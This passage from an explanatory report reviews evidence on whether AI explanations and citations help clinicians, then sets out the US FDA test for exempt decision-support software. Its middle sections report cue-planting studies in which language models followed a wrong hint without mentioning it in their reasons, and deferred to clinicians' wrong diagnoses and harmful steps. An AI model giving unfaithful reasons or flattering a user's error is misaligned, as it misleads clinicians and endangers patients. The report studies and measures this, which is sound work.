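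Results probably vary between experiments partly because an explanation exposes an error only if the error shows up in the explanation and the clinician can recognise it there. If an explanation wrongly cites digestive disease, anyone who reads the record can see that the patient doesn't have it, but far fewer people know what a heat map for heart failure should look like. If the AI has misjudged a real shadow on the lung, a faithful heat map will highlight the shadow and look reasonable.

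Explanations also take effort to read, which might be why the clinicians in the breast cancer study did worse as the detail increased. They found the more detailed versions harder to understand and didn't trust them more than the simpler ones. The sleep scorers took longer when they had explanations. AICare reduced perceived workload, but the comparison was with reading tables of results, not with using a simpler AI.

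### Expertise

Explanations could plausibly help less experienced clinicians most, because they have more to learn from them. For example, an arrow pointing to a collapsed lung doesn't help a radiologist who has already seen it. The 2023 X-ray experiment supports this, but the broader research on AI assistance is mixed. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine cases, non-experts more in six, and experts more in two.

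Experts tend to be more sceptical of AI. Four of five studies found that experts trusted it less or considered it less helpful, and two found that they were less likely to follow wrong advice. This may be reasonable, since a doctor who is right more often than the AI gains from its advice only if she can recognise when the AI is right and she is wrong.

Explanations might help a clinician pick out those cases. Jackson and colleagues report that, in a study by Prinster and colleagues, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. An expert can combine a tentative suggestion with her own reading of the image, whereas a non-expert may have little to add. But in a study of neurology decisions, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

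The AICare study suggests that senior and junior clinicians may use the same explanation differently. In screen recordings of 12 participants, the nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the three junior clinicians, and moved more often between past trends and current results. Zhu and colleagues describe the seniors as testing the AI's logic and the juniors as using the AI to organise their own analysis.

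The accuracy results show the same pattern, but the samples are too small to rely on. Senior staff were right about 20 of 25 patients with AICare and 14 of 25 without it. Junior staff were right about 9 of 15 with it and 11 of 15 without it, so the apparent harm to them amounts to two patients. If a larger study confirmed that harm, the tool would be misleading the staff most likely to want its help.

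### Making clinicians commit first

If clinicians accept explanations too readily, a tool could make them think before they see its answer. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing. The tool might ask for the clinician's own diagnosis first, delay the AI's diagnosis, or show it only on request.

The best-known experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), tested all three on members of the public choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants who used these designs relied less on wrong suggestions than those who saw only a suggestion with an explanation. They tended to dislike the designs that worked best, which is a serious obstacle for a tool that busy doctors can ignore.

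The evidence from clinicians is less consistent. The sleep scorers counted arousals more accurately when they worked alone before seeing the AI's suggestions than when they had the suggestions from the start. But working alone first also meant they went through the recording twice, and the order had no clear effect on whether they marked the right moments. When they revised their work, they added many markings and removed very few. Without explanations, only one of the eight removed any. Working alone first may have led them to keep their mistakes as well as their correct answers.

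In one study in the review by Jackson and colleagues, clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment, the opposite of what cognitive forcing would predict. This could happen if the AI is clearly better than the clinicians, because anything that makes them more attached to their first answer then does harm. Asking clinicians for their own answer first makes more sense when they and the AI are about equally good and tend to make different mistakes.

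Another approach is to give clinicians evidence or past cases to compare. Cabitza and colleagues (2025) tested an interface that presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and ten clinicians were more accurate with it than with a single prediction. In an earlier study by the same group, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. These were the only two of six studies in the imaging review that explicitly tested safety and found a benefit. The review suggests that such formats work because they require comparison, while clinicians can accept a heat map at a glance. This explanation is plausible, but two studies from one research group, with 26 participants in total, are not enough to establish it.

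### Real patients

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who knew they were in a study and whose answers affected nobody. Only two of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed how clinicians' use of AI changed over time. None gave clinicians feedback on how well they were using it. With experience, doctors could get more from explanations because they learn what a normal one looks like, or less because they stop reading them.

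The imaging review found four studies in real or nearly real clinical conditions. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heat maps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, and according to the review they didn't change their diagnoses. The tool showed the prediction and the heat map together, so even if diagnoses had changed, it would have been unclear which was responsible. Another study reported better grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres.

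None of the 51 imaging studies measured whether patients did better. A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment and the new treatment works better, so an improvement of one or two points in accuracy could leave patients no better off. An explanation could also help patients without making diagnoses more accurate, for example if it lets a doctor check the result faster and start treatment sooner.

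Walker and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial of an AI model that guided the prevention of blood clots in hospitalised children. Jackson and colleagues cite it as a case in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgment, and outcomes did not change. Better explanations might have persuaded the clinicians, but that would have helped the children only if the model was right. A hospital could test whether explanations help by including them with the model's recommendations on some wards but not others, then comparing how many children developed clots and how many had bleeding from the treatment.

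## Reasons and citations written by language models

Most of the explanations in these experiments, such as heat maps and lists of inputs, came from calculations on the model. A language model explains an answer by writing more text. Unlike a heat map, that text can compare two diagnoses or cite a guideline, but the model generates it the same way it generates the answer, so it can be wrong in the same ways.

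### How the model produces its reasons

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient needs a CT scan, and the model's answer begins with "Yes". The model then tends to give reasons for a scan, because they fit the "Yes" better than reasons against one. Those written reasons can't have produced the "Yes", because they didn't exist yet.

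Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which often makes the answer more accurate. But some of the written steps may not affect the answer, and the reasoning may leave out something that did. Unlike a SHAP share, a written reason has no formula linking it to the model's internal calculation.

A clinician can still check a good deal of what she reads.

| What she sees | What she can check | What she can't tell from it |
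|---|---|---|
| A reason in the answer | Whether its facts match the record and the argument makes medical sense | Whether it is why the model gave this answer |
| Displayed reasoning | Whether the model misread a value or overlooked another diagnosis | Whether the steps are complete, or affected the answer |
| A citation | Whether the source exists, supports the claim and covers patients like hers | Whether the answer came from that source, or whether other sources disagree |

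The displayed reasoning may also differ from what the model wrote. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* points out that products may hide the full text, show a summary by a smaller model, or display only labels such as "analysing". A doctor who reads a summary can't tell what it left out.

### Testing reasons with a planted cue

Researchers can test a language model's stated reasons by adding a cue to a question. If the cue changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation isn't faithful. This is similar to swapping the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, but it tests the explanation as well as the model.

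*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons language models give for their answers to 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One example from the paper describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, for whom the correct answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. In the cue test, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", which for this boy would be a different immune disorder. If a model switched to B and cited the repeated infections, its explanation would sound reasonable because both diseases cause them, but it would omit the hint that actually changed the answer.

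Without hints, the three models answered between 86% and 92% of the questions correctly. The table shows what happened when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Following the hint is partly understandable, because a model may treat a confident statement from the user as an instruction, but leaving the hint out of the explanation is harder to excuse. Claude's mentions of the hint didn't make it more accurate, but they would at least have given readers a reason to discount the answer. The researchers searched for mentions automatically and may have missed subtle ones. They also tested 2025 models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

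Models have changed since 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that a model's answers could depend on the position of the correct option in earlier examples. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test, always putting the correct answer at B in the examples, and found almost no effect.

Their other test is less convincing. Each model had to quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning, and the researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, and the researchers take this as a sign that many of the stated steps didn't matter. But a doctor's diagnosis would often stay the same after one finding was removed, because several findings usually point the same way. The researchers also report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them. This is true only as a rate among the few questions each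 model had first got wrong, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

A model's full reasoning can be worth reading if the product shows it, because it may mention misleading cues that the answer leaves out. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) planted such cues in 1,153 medical questions and found that models mentioned them far more often in their reasoning than in the visible answer. Models were less likely to mention cues that simply asserted an answer than cues that offered false clinical evidence. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which was not a medical study, one model acknowledged the hint in about 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its final answers. *Lie to Me* also found no consistent relationship between the length of a model's reasoning and its faithfulness.

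### When the cue is the doctor's own opinion

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses cues that are more realistic on a ward than telling the model that the correct answer is option B. They include a colleague's opinion, a patient's belief and a local practice. In real use, the most common cue may be the doctor's own suspicion, typed in along with the facts of the case.

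Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models in a simulation using 61 published cases. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the case again, with a clinician's lists and an instruction to do its own analysis.

When the lists came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain may come from better reasoning, but some is copying. When the clinician's list was plausible but lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 points less often. This drop ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, to almost none for Gemini 3 Pro.

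The misleading lists also contained next steps that clinicians had judged potentially harmful. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest repeated 11%. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average share repeated across all models from 32% to 5%, while retaining 73% of the expert's helpful steps. Running every question 20 times would cost more, but a hospital could automate it.

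A doctor who mentions her diagnosis may therefore get the same diagnosis back with reasons, and mistake it for an independent second opinion. Lopez and colleagues also had the clinician argue with the model after it had chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o accepted the clinician's diagnosis 100% of the time when the clinician was right and 97% of the time when the clinician was wrong, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. When GPT-5 used more reasoning, it kept a correct diagnosis 94% of the time instead of 54% when the clinician argued for a wrong one. But when GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician was right, it changed its diagnosis only 26% of the time, down from 86%.

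Telling the model "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses in the three models tested, and kept the benefit of expert input. A simpler precaution is to give the model only the facts at first. A doctor can still follow the earlier advice to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's by writing her diagnosis down and not telling the model.

### Forty-six physicians and a tool that cites its sources

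Clinicians can check citations more reliably than a model's written reasons, because the source exists independently of the model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how physicians use citations. Their tool, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then gives an answer with the passages it relied on. In this experiment the model chose one of several options and gave no written argument, so the study tests citations without persuasive prose.

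The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer and its sources, and rated whether each source supported that answer. They could then change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Overall, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

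The switch and hold rates, the measures of appropriate reliance described earlier, were both about 64%, but they depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | Saw a supporting citation | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

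A citation can have both effects because the physician doesn't know whether CORA is right. She knows only that it disagrees with her and that a passage seems to support it. In the table, physicians changed their answer in 108 of 144 cases with apparent support (75%) and in 19 of 75 without it (25%). These changes corrected errors when CORA was right and introduced them when it was wrong.

The physicians were often sensible to be persuaded, since CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements with apparent support (84%). It was also right in 50 of the 75 without support, but the physicians rejected 33 of those 50 correct answers. This makes it less impressive that they resisted nearly all the wrong advice that lacked support (92% in the table). By the study's counts, CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of all 736 decisions, which is better than the physicians did with its help.

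The danger is that a passage can match the topic without answering the question. It may cover the right disease and drug but not which patients should get the drug. Chanda and colleagues write that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. This seems too strong, because a guideline can correctly recommend a treatment for most patients even though that treatment is wrong for the patient in the question.

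The study can't show that the citations caused these differences, because the physicians rated the support themselves, and a physician already inclined to change her answer may rate a passage as more supportive. The 35% is also based on only 23 decisions, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. To test whether the citations caused the differences, researchers could randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, or no passages.

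The overall gain in accuracy is also hard to attribute, because no group saw CORA's answer without citations or simply took a second look at the question. The researchers also used only the 45% of the original questions for which the tool classified the evidence it found as sufficient. In practice, the library won't always contain an answer to a doctor's question.

### How often citations support the answer

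Physicians in the CORA study judged that 60.6% of citations supported the answer they accompanied. For 80.2% of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, a majority found at least one supporting citation. CORA answered 92.9% of those questions correctly, compared with 65.8% of the rest. A supporting citation is therefore a useful sign that an answer is correct, although an answer without one isn't necessarily wrong.

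These figures may be too favorable because every passage came from a library that the researchers had chosen. A chatbot that writes references from memory can invent them. The raters also agreed only moderately at best about individual citations. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of other models in which medical citations often failed to support the attached claims and sometimes contradicted them.

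The percentages matter less if nobody opens the sources. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a 2026 study of Google's AI summaries in which fewer than 1% of searchers clicked a link to the source. In another experiment that both papers cite, citations raised people's trust in answers even when the researchers picked the citations at random. The people studied were members of the public, and doctors may check sources more often. The physicians in the CORA study probably read more carefully than they would on a busy ward, because they had to rate every source before they could continue and the relevant sentences were already highlighted.

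### Written explanations for the public and for physicians

Written explanations may affect doctors and patients differently. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to decide whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image-reading AI gave its diagnosis and confidence, and was right about ten of the 12. Some participants saw only this output, while others also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

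GPT-4V received a diagnosis from a separate image-reading AI and wrote reasons for it, so its text couldn't be a direct account of how that AI had decided. When the image-reading AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape, border and colour as if they met the criteria for melanoma.

The table shows how much the AI's help changed the public's accuracy, in percentage points.

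| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations gave the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. They were better overall because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, they would do more good than harm, compared with the diagnosis alone, if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. That average would not lessen the harm to a patient whose melanoma the AI had missed. Zewe's MIT news article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that vague or generic explanations were more convincing.

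The 153 primary-care physicians had a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph without a list of options. Without AI, they were right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They improved most when given the diagnosis alone (25.8 points) and least with a written explanation (17.7), but this difference could easily be chance. Written explanations did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

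Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted wrong advice, since it barely changed their accuracy. The physicians may instead have had few correct answers to lose. A physician who would have been wrong anyway scores the same after following a wrong suggestion. If physicians were right as often on the cases the AI got wrong as they were overall, all 153 physicians together had only about 44 correct answers to lose. In the CORA study, physicians started at 71% accuracy and abandoned many correct answers when the tool was wrong. Chanda and colleagues also cite a trial in which flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians less accurate even though they had received training in AI.

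Xu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty by giving 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more, which supports the idea that expertise protects people from relying on it too much. The share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points when they saw the AI's answer with a written explanation before giving their own.

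### Whether to show the reasoning at all

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that developers should limit displayed reasoning in high-stakes settings and that users shouldn't ask for reasons. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like a thinker. According to the paper, a doctor defers to the system when she also believes it knows more than she does, since she wouldn't ask just any thinking person to calculate a dose. The paper cites a paediatric care study in which some participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

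The paper reports no experiment of its own, and its recommendation seems too broad. Without the model's reasons, a doctor would lose a chance to notice that it had misread a laboratory result. The paper's warning is more persuasive for decisions that the doctor can't check, where even an accurate account of how the model reached a wrong answer could convince her that the answer was right.

### Checking one answer

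An invented example shows what checking involves. A doctor wants to prescribe apixaban, which prevents blood clots, to an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The patient weighs 68 kg, and her creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is 118 micromoles per litre. A language model recommends 2.5 mg twice a day because she is over 80 and has reduced kidney function, and it cites the dosing section of a guideline.

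Both reasons are true and the cited section exists, but the section recommends the lower dose only if a patient meets at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine of 133 or more. She meets one, and a separate rule for severe kidney disease doesn't apply to her, so she should get 5 mg twice a day. The lower dose could leave her less protected against a stroke.

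The times below are rough guesses.

| Check | Error it could expose | Time | Finds this error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer's facts with the record | A wrong or outdated value | 20 seconds | No |
| Open the source | An invented reference | 20 seconds | No |
| Read the rule and apply each condition to her | A source that is on topic but doesn't support the answer | 1 minute | Yes |
| Look for a newer edition | Withdrawn advice | 30 seconds | No |
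| Search her record for anything the answer left out | A medicine that interacts with apixaban | 2 minutes | No |
| Ask again in a new chat without suggesting a dose | An answer that echoed the doctor | 1 minute | Perhaps |

All six checks take about five minutes, so a doctor with 12 such questions a day would spend an hour on them. The CORA study estimated that physicians would need 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or under two minutes each, including the time to give their own answers. That leaves time to read a highlighted passage, but probably not to search for what it omits.

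If the doctor has time for only one check, she should probably read the rule, since opening the source would only reassure her. A tool could make this faster by quoting the rule's three conditions beside the patient's values, so she could see in a few seconds that two are not met. Chanda and colleagues suggest that tools should also indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. Whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation also helps determine whether the US Food and Drug Administration regulates the software as a medical device.

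Clinicians can check a dose relatively easily against a written rule. A diagnosis is harder to check because a citation can confirm that silver hair and repeated infections suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, but not that a particular boy has it.

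## The US test: can the clinician independently review the basis?

A doctor could catch the wrong apixaban dose because the rule behind it was short, public and easy to apply. In the United States, software that lets a professional check its recommendations this way may not count as a medical device, in which case its maker can sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### Four criteria

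Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and it is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*. To qualify, the maker must intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline
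3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease
4. to enable that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient

Software has to meet all four criteria. A program that reads chest X-rays is therefore a device, however well it explains its output, and so are nearly all the image-reading tools in the experiments described earlier. A single lactate result counts as medical information, while a continuous stream of glucose readings counts as a pattern.

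The independent-review criterion concerns the maker's intent, so a tool could apparently meet it even if few clinicians ever opened the sources.

Many products combine several functions, and each one must qualify for the exemption separately. A health-record system might include vaccination reminders that are exempt and a sepsis alarm that counts as a device. The government can withdraw the exemption from a function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but it must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment.

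### What the FDA recommends showing

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. For the independent-review criterion, the guidance recommends four kinds of information. The table gives invented examples for a tool that lists blood pressure medicines for a family doctor to consider.

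| Information | What the FDA recommends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The tool's purpose, its users and the patients it is for | For family doctors treating adults with high blood pressure |
| Inputs | The data it needs, why they matter, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Needs a kidney result from the past three months |
| Development and validation | A plain-language account of the method, the data and the results of clinical studies | Built from 40,000 records at six clinics; not tested in patients over 85 |
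| This patient | Relevant facts about the patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values | No potassium result on record |

Only the information about the patient changes from case to case. The rest is system-level information, which a maker can put in the labelling.

The FDA asks for a plain-language account of the basis for a recommendation, even if the software is complex or proprietary. It does not ask for an intelligible model or any particular explanation method, such as feature attribution. A maker can summarise the general approach at a level of detail that suits the user. The FDA adds that it helps to show a professional how the logic applied to her patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

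The recommendations don't include a test of faithfulness, so a maker could list "key variables" that a post-hoc method had wrongly picked out.

The FDA's examples of tools that meet the criterion include one that suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and daily step count. It describes in plain language how the algorithm uses these inputs, compares the patient with similar people, and shows how many days have no step data. A doctor who knows that her patient often leaves his tracker at home has a good reason to discount the result, even if she doesn't know the formula.

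The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends putting the most relevant information first, with more detail available. This fits Brown and colleagues' survey, in which nurses and physicians strongly preferred short explanations. The FDA's recommendations are not binding, and a maker may meet the criterion in another way.

### Why urgent decisions fail

In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet the independent-review criterion, even with more disclosure, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

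The FDA bases this partly on automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or fail to act because the system did not prompt her. According to the FDA, the bias gets worse in urgent situations because people don't have time to consider other information.

Critics object that the statute doesn't mention urgency. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that the lawyer Brad Thompson attacked the urgency condition when it appeared in the 2022 version of the guidance. According to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022), that version attached the condition to the criterion about supporting or providing recommendations. The 2026 version mostly attaches it to independent review, which makes more sense because a doctor with 30 seconds can receive a recommendation but can't assess the studies behind it.

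The law firm Cooley objects on different grounds in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, arguing that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA's only source on automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper. Clinicians in many of the experiments described earlier followed wrong advice, which is newer evidence that over-reliance is common. But most of those experiments did not put clinicians under time pressure, so they don't show that urgency makes over-reliance worse.

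The FDA also doesn't define "time-critical". Its examples treat a prediction of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device function, but not an estimate of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. A maker whose tool predicts what will happen in the next two weeks has little guidance.

### Repairing two tools that fail

Two of the FDA's examples fail only the independent-review criterion. One is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram, using her medical record and the radiologist's written report. The decision isn't urgent, the labelling states the purpose and users, and the developers trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites.

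The doctor has too little information about which facts the tool takes from the record and the report. She also can't find out whether the developers validated it on separate patients, or how cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. The tool shows her its recommendations but not the key variables that influenced them.

The maker could fix the first two faults with better documentation that lists the inputs, describes the development and validation data, and preferably reports results separately for women with dense breasts, in whom mammograms miss more cancers. Fixing the third requires a change to the output. The screen might show that ultrasound is listed because the report describes dense breasts and the patient's sister had breast cancer, and that the record contains no genetic test result.

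The maker could read these reasons directly from an additive model but would need a post-hoc explanation for a black box. The FDA's example doesn't distinguish between the two.

The other tool that fails the test ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies for outcomes in similar patients. It shows the doctor which facts it uses from the patient's record. But the doctor can't open the full study reports, and the tool doesn't show which studies best match the patient or list other considerations, such as warnings on the drug labels.

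The FDA's guidance gives an example of how to fix this, a tool that ranks cancer drugs in much the same way but meets the criterion. The tool shows how it selected the studies, provides the full reports, and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether it was randomised. It also identifies the closest matches and displays the warnings on the drugs' labels.

With the repaired depression tool, a doctor could notice, for example, that the study behind the top-ranked drug excluded people over 65 and that her patient is 78. But if the ranking draws on eight studies that each take 15 minutes to read, she would need two hours to read them all. In practice she would depend on summaries and a choice of closest matches that come from the tool she is supposed to be checking.

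### A sepsis alert, a risk score and a language model

The FDA lists a sepsis alert as an example of a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The ward system that estimated the 71-year-old woman's risk at 50% would almost certainly be a device too, since it predicts deterioration within 24 hours. Another of the FDA's examples, which analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration, fails all four criteria.

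Making a program easy to understand wouldn't change this. A program that calculated a points score like NEWS2 and sounded an alarm would still support an urgent decision, although a nurse could check its arithmetic in seconds. The FDA's reasoning seems weakest here, because the FDA assumes that clinicians making urgent decisions won't have time to review the basis.

An additive risk score for decisions that aren't urgent should easily meet the independent-review criterion if it comes with its validation results and a description of the patients used to develop it, because the doctor can see how much each factor contributes. For example, a program might give a patient three points for smoking, two for blood pressure, one for weight and four for a blood marker of heart strain, then convert the total of ten into an 18% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years.

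However, a single risk figure may still count as a specific output rather than a recommendation for the doctor to consider. The FDA handles this through enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce the device rules. Its examples include a cardiovascular score with inputs much like these. That discretion would not cover the same score if it predicted events within 24 hours or used genetic variants with no established relevance.

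A black box with the same inputs and purpose as an additive formula could also qualify if its maker gave doctors enough information to review the basis for its recommendations, but showing how the inputs led to one patient's figure would be much harder.

A language model that cites its sources is the least certain case. Suppose a maker designs one to answer doctors' questions about long-term medicines, such as the earlier one about apixaban. If it only links to the guideline, the doctor has a source but doesn't know how the rule applies to her patient. If it quotes the three conditions beside the patient's age, weight and creatinine, and flags any missing data, it resembles an FDA example of software that meets the criterion by matching patients with kidney failure to a treatment guideline.

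The maker would still have to describe how the software was developed and validated. A maker that builds on another company's model may not know what data the model was trained on, and so can't easily tell the doctor whether the data represent her patients. Accuracy on exam questions would also be little evidence of how well the software handles dosing for 82-year-olds with reduced kidney function.

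The tool also recommends one dose rather than a list of options. The FDA will exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate, but in this example the model didn't recommend the appropriate dose. The policy presumably depends on the tool's purpose, not on whether each answer is right. But the maker of a tool that accepts any question can't know in advance which questions have a single appropriate answer.

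The range of possible questions also makes urgency hard to assess. A doctor might ask about a routine prescription and later about a patient in shock. If the maker intends the tool to support both decisions, the second use is a device function. The guidance doesn't say whether a warning against urgent use would be enough if doctors regularly ignored it.

### What changed from 2022

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the 2026 guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version in some respects.

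| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Device | Enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Device | The FDA deleted this statement and gives enforcement discretion to several examples |
| Urgent decisions | Device, under the recommendation criterion | Still a device, now mainly under the independent-review criterion |
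| Description of the algorithm | Detailed disclosure | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant information first |

Lawyers disagree about the change on single recommendations. Cooley writes that software giving a single recommendation can now be considered non-device decision support. Gonzalez and Newberger say that it still fails the recommendation criterion and that the FDA is choosing not to regulate it. The guidance supports their reading, since the FDA needs enforcement discretion only for software that the rules cover. The difference matters to software makers because the FDA can withdraw its discretion more easily than Congress can change the statute.

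Under the 2022 approach, a maker could avoid regulation by adding alternatives that no sensible doctor would choose. The new policy removes the incentive to do this, but according to the law firm Covington, the FDA doesn't explain how a maker should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate.

### Generative AI and later FDA action

The 2026 guidance mentions AI only as one example of a method that a maker might need to describe. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't address how AI products could meet the criteria or how the FDA will regulate chatbots for clinicians.

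On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions for the public in it. The discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently a tool acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. It also suggests testing these tools somewhat like doctors, first with assessments of knowledge and safe behaviour, then with checks in realistic clinical conditions.

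A tool's independence can change within a single conversation. It might start with general information about a disease and end by telling the doctor what to prescribe. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA raises this problem in its paper but leaves its existing policy on decision support unchanged.

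The FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which generative tools are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, the day the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked the agency to keep non-device software out of any new framework.

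The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That could take years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and Covington notes that key guidance came years after a 2021 action plan. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that the work was still under way in October 2026.

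### When the software is a device

If decision support is a device and the FDA enforces the rules, the maker has to meet the requirements for the device's level of risk, which often include FDA review before sale. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none that used generative AI.

No general rule requires a device to explain each output. A sepsis alarm that shows only a score can reach the market if the FDA accepts the evidence for its intended use. The independent-review criterion is used to decide whether software is exempt from device regulation, so software regulated as a device doesn't have to meet it.

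In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. They recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development, performance and limits. They recommend explaining its logic only when that information is available, so a manufacturer can follow the principles without explaining individual outputs of a black-box device.

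In January 2025, the FDA also issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to 24x7's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Devices*, the recommendations cover design, testing, risk management and monitoring after sale, and the agency asked for comments on transparency and bias. Finalising the draft would not by itself create a duty to explain each output, since FDA guidance generally consists of recommendations. Separate disclosure rules apply to some health-record software, whether or not it is a device.

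The law therefore treats review by the FDA and review by the doctor as alternatives, which resembles the earlier dispute over whether testing can replace explanation. The two reviews aren't equally strong, though. The maker of an exempt tool should describe its validation, but the FDA doesn't check the quality of that validation before sale, so a doctor would have to notice for herself that a study was too small or that its patients were unlike hers. Gonzalez and Newberger worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has validated them properly.

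### Whether seeing the basis is enough

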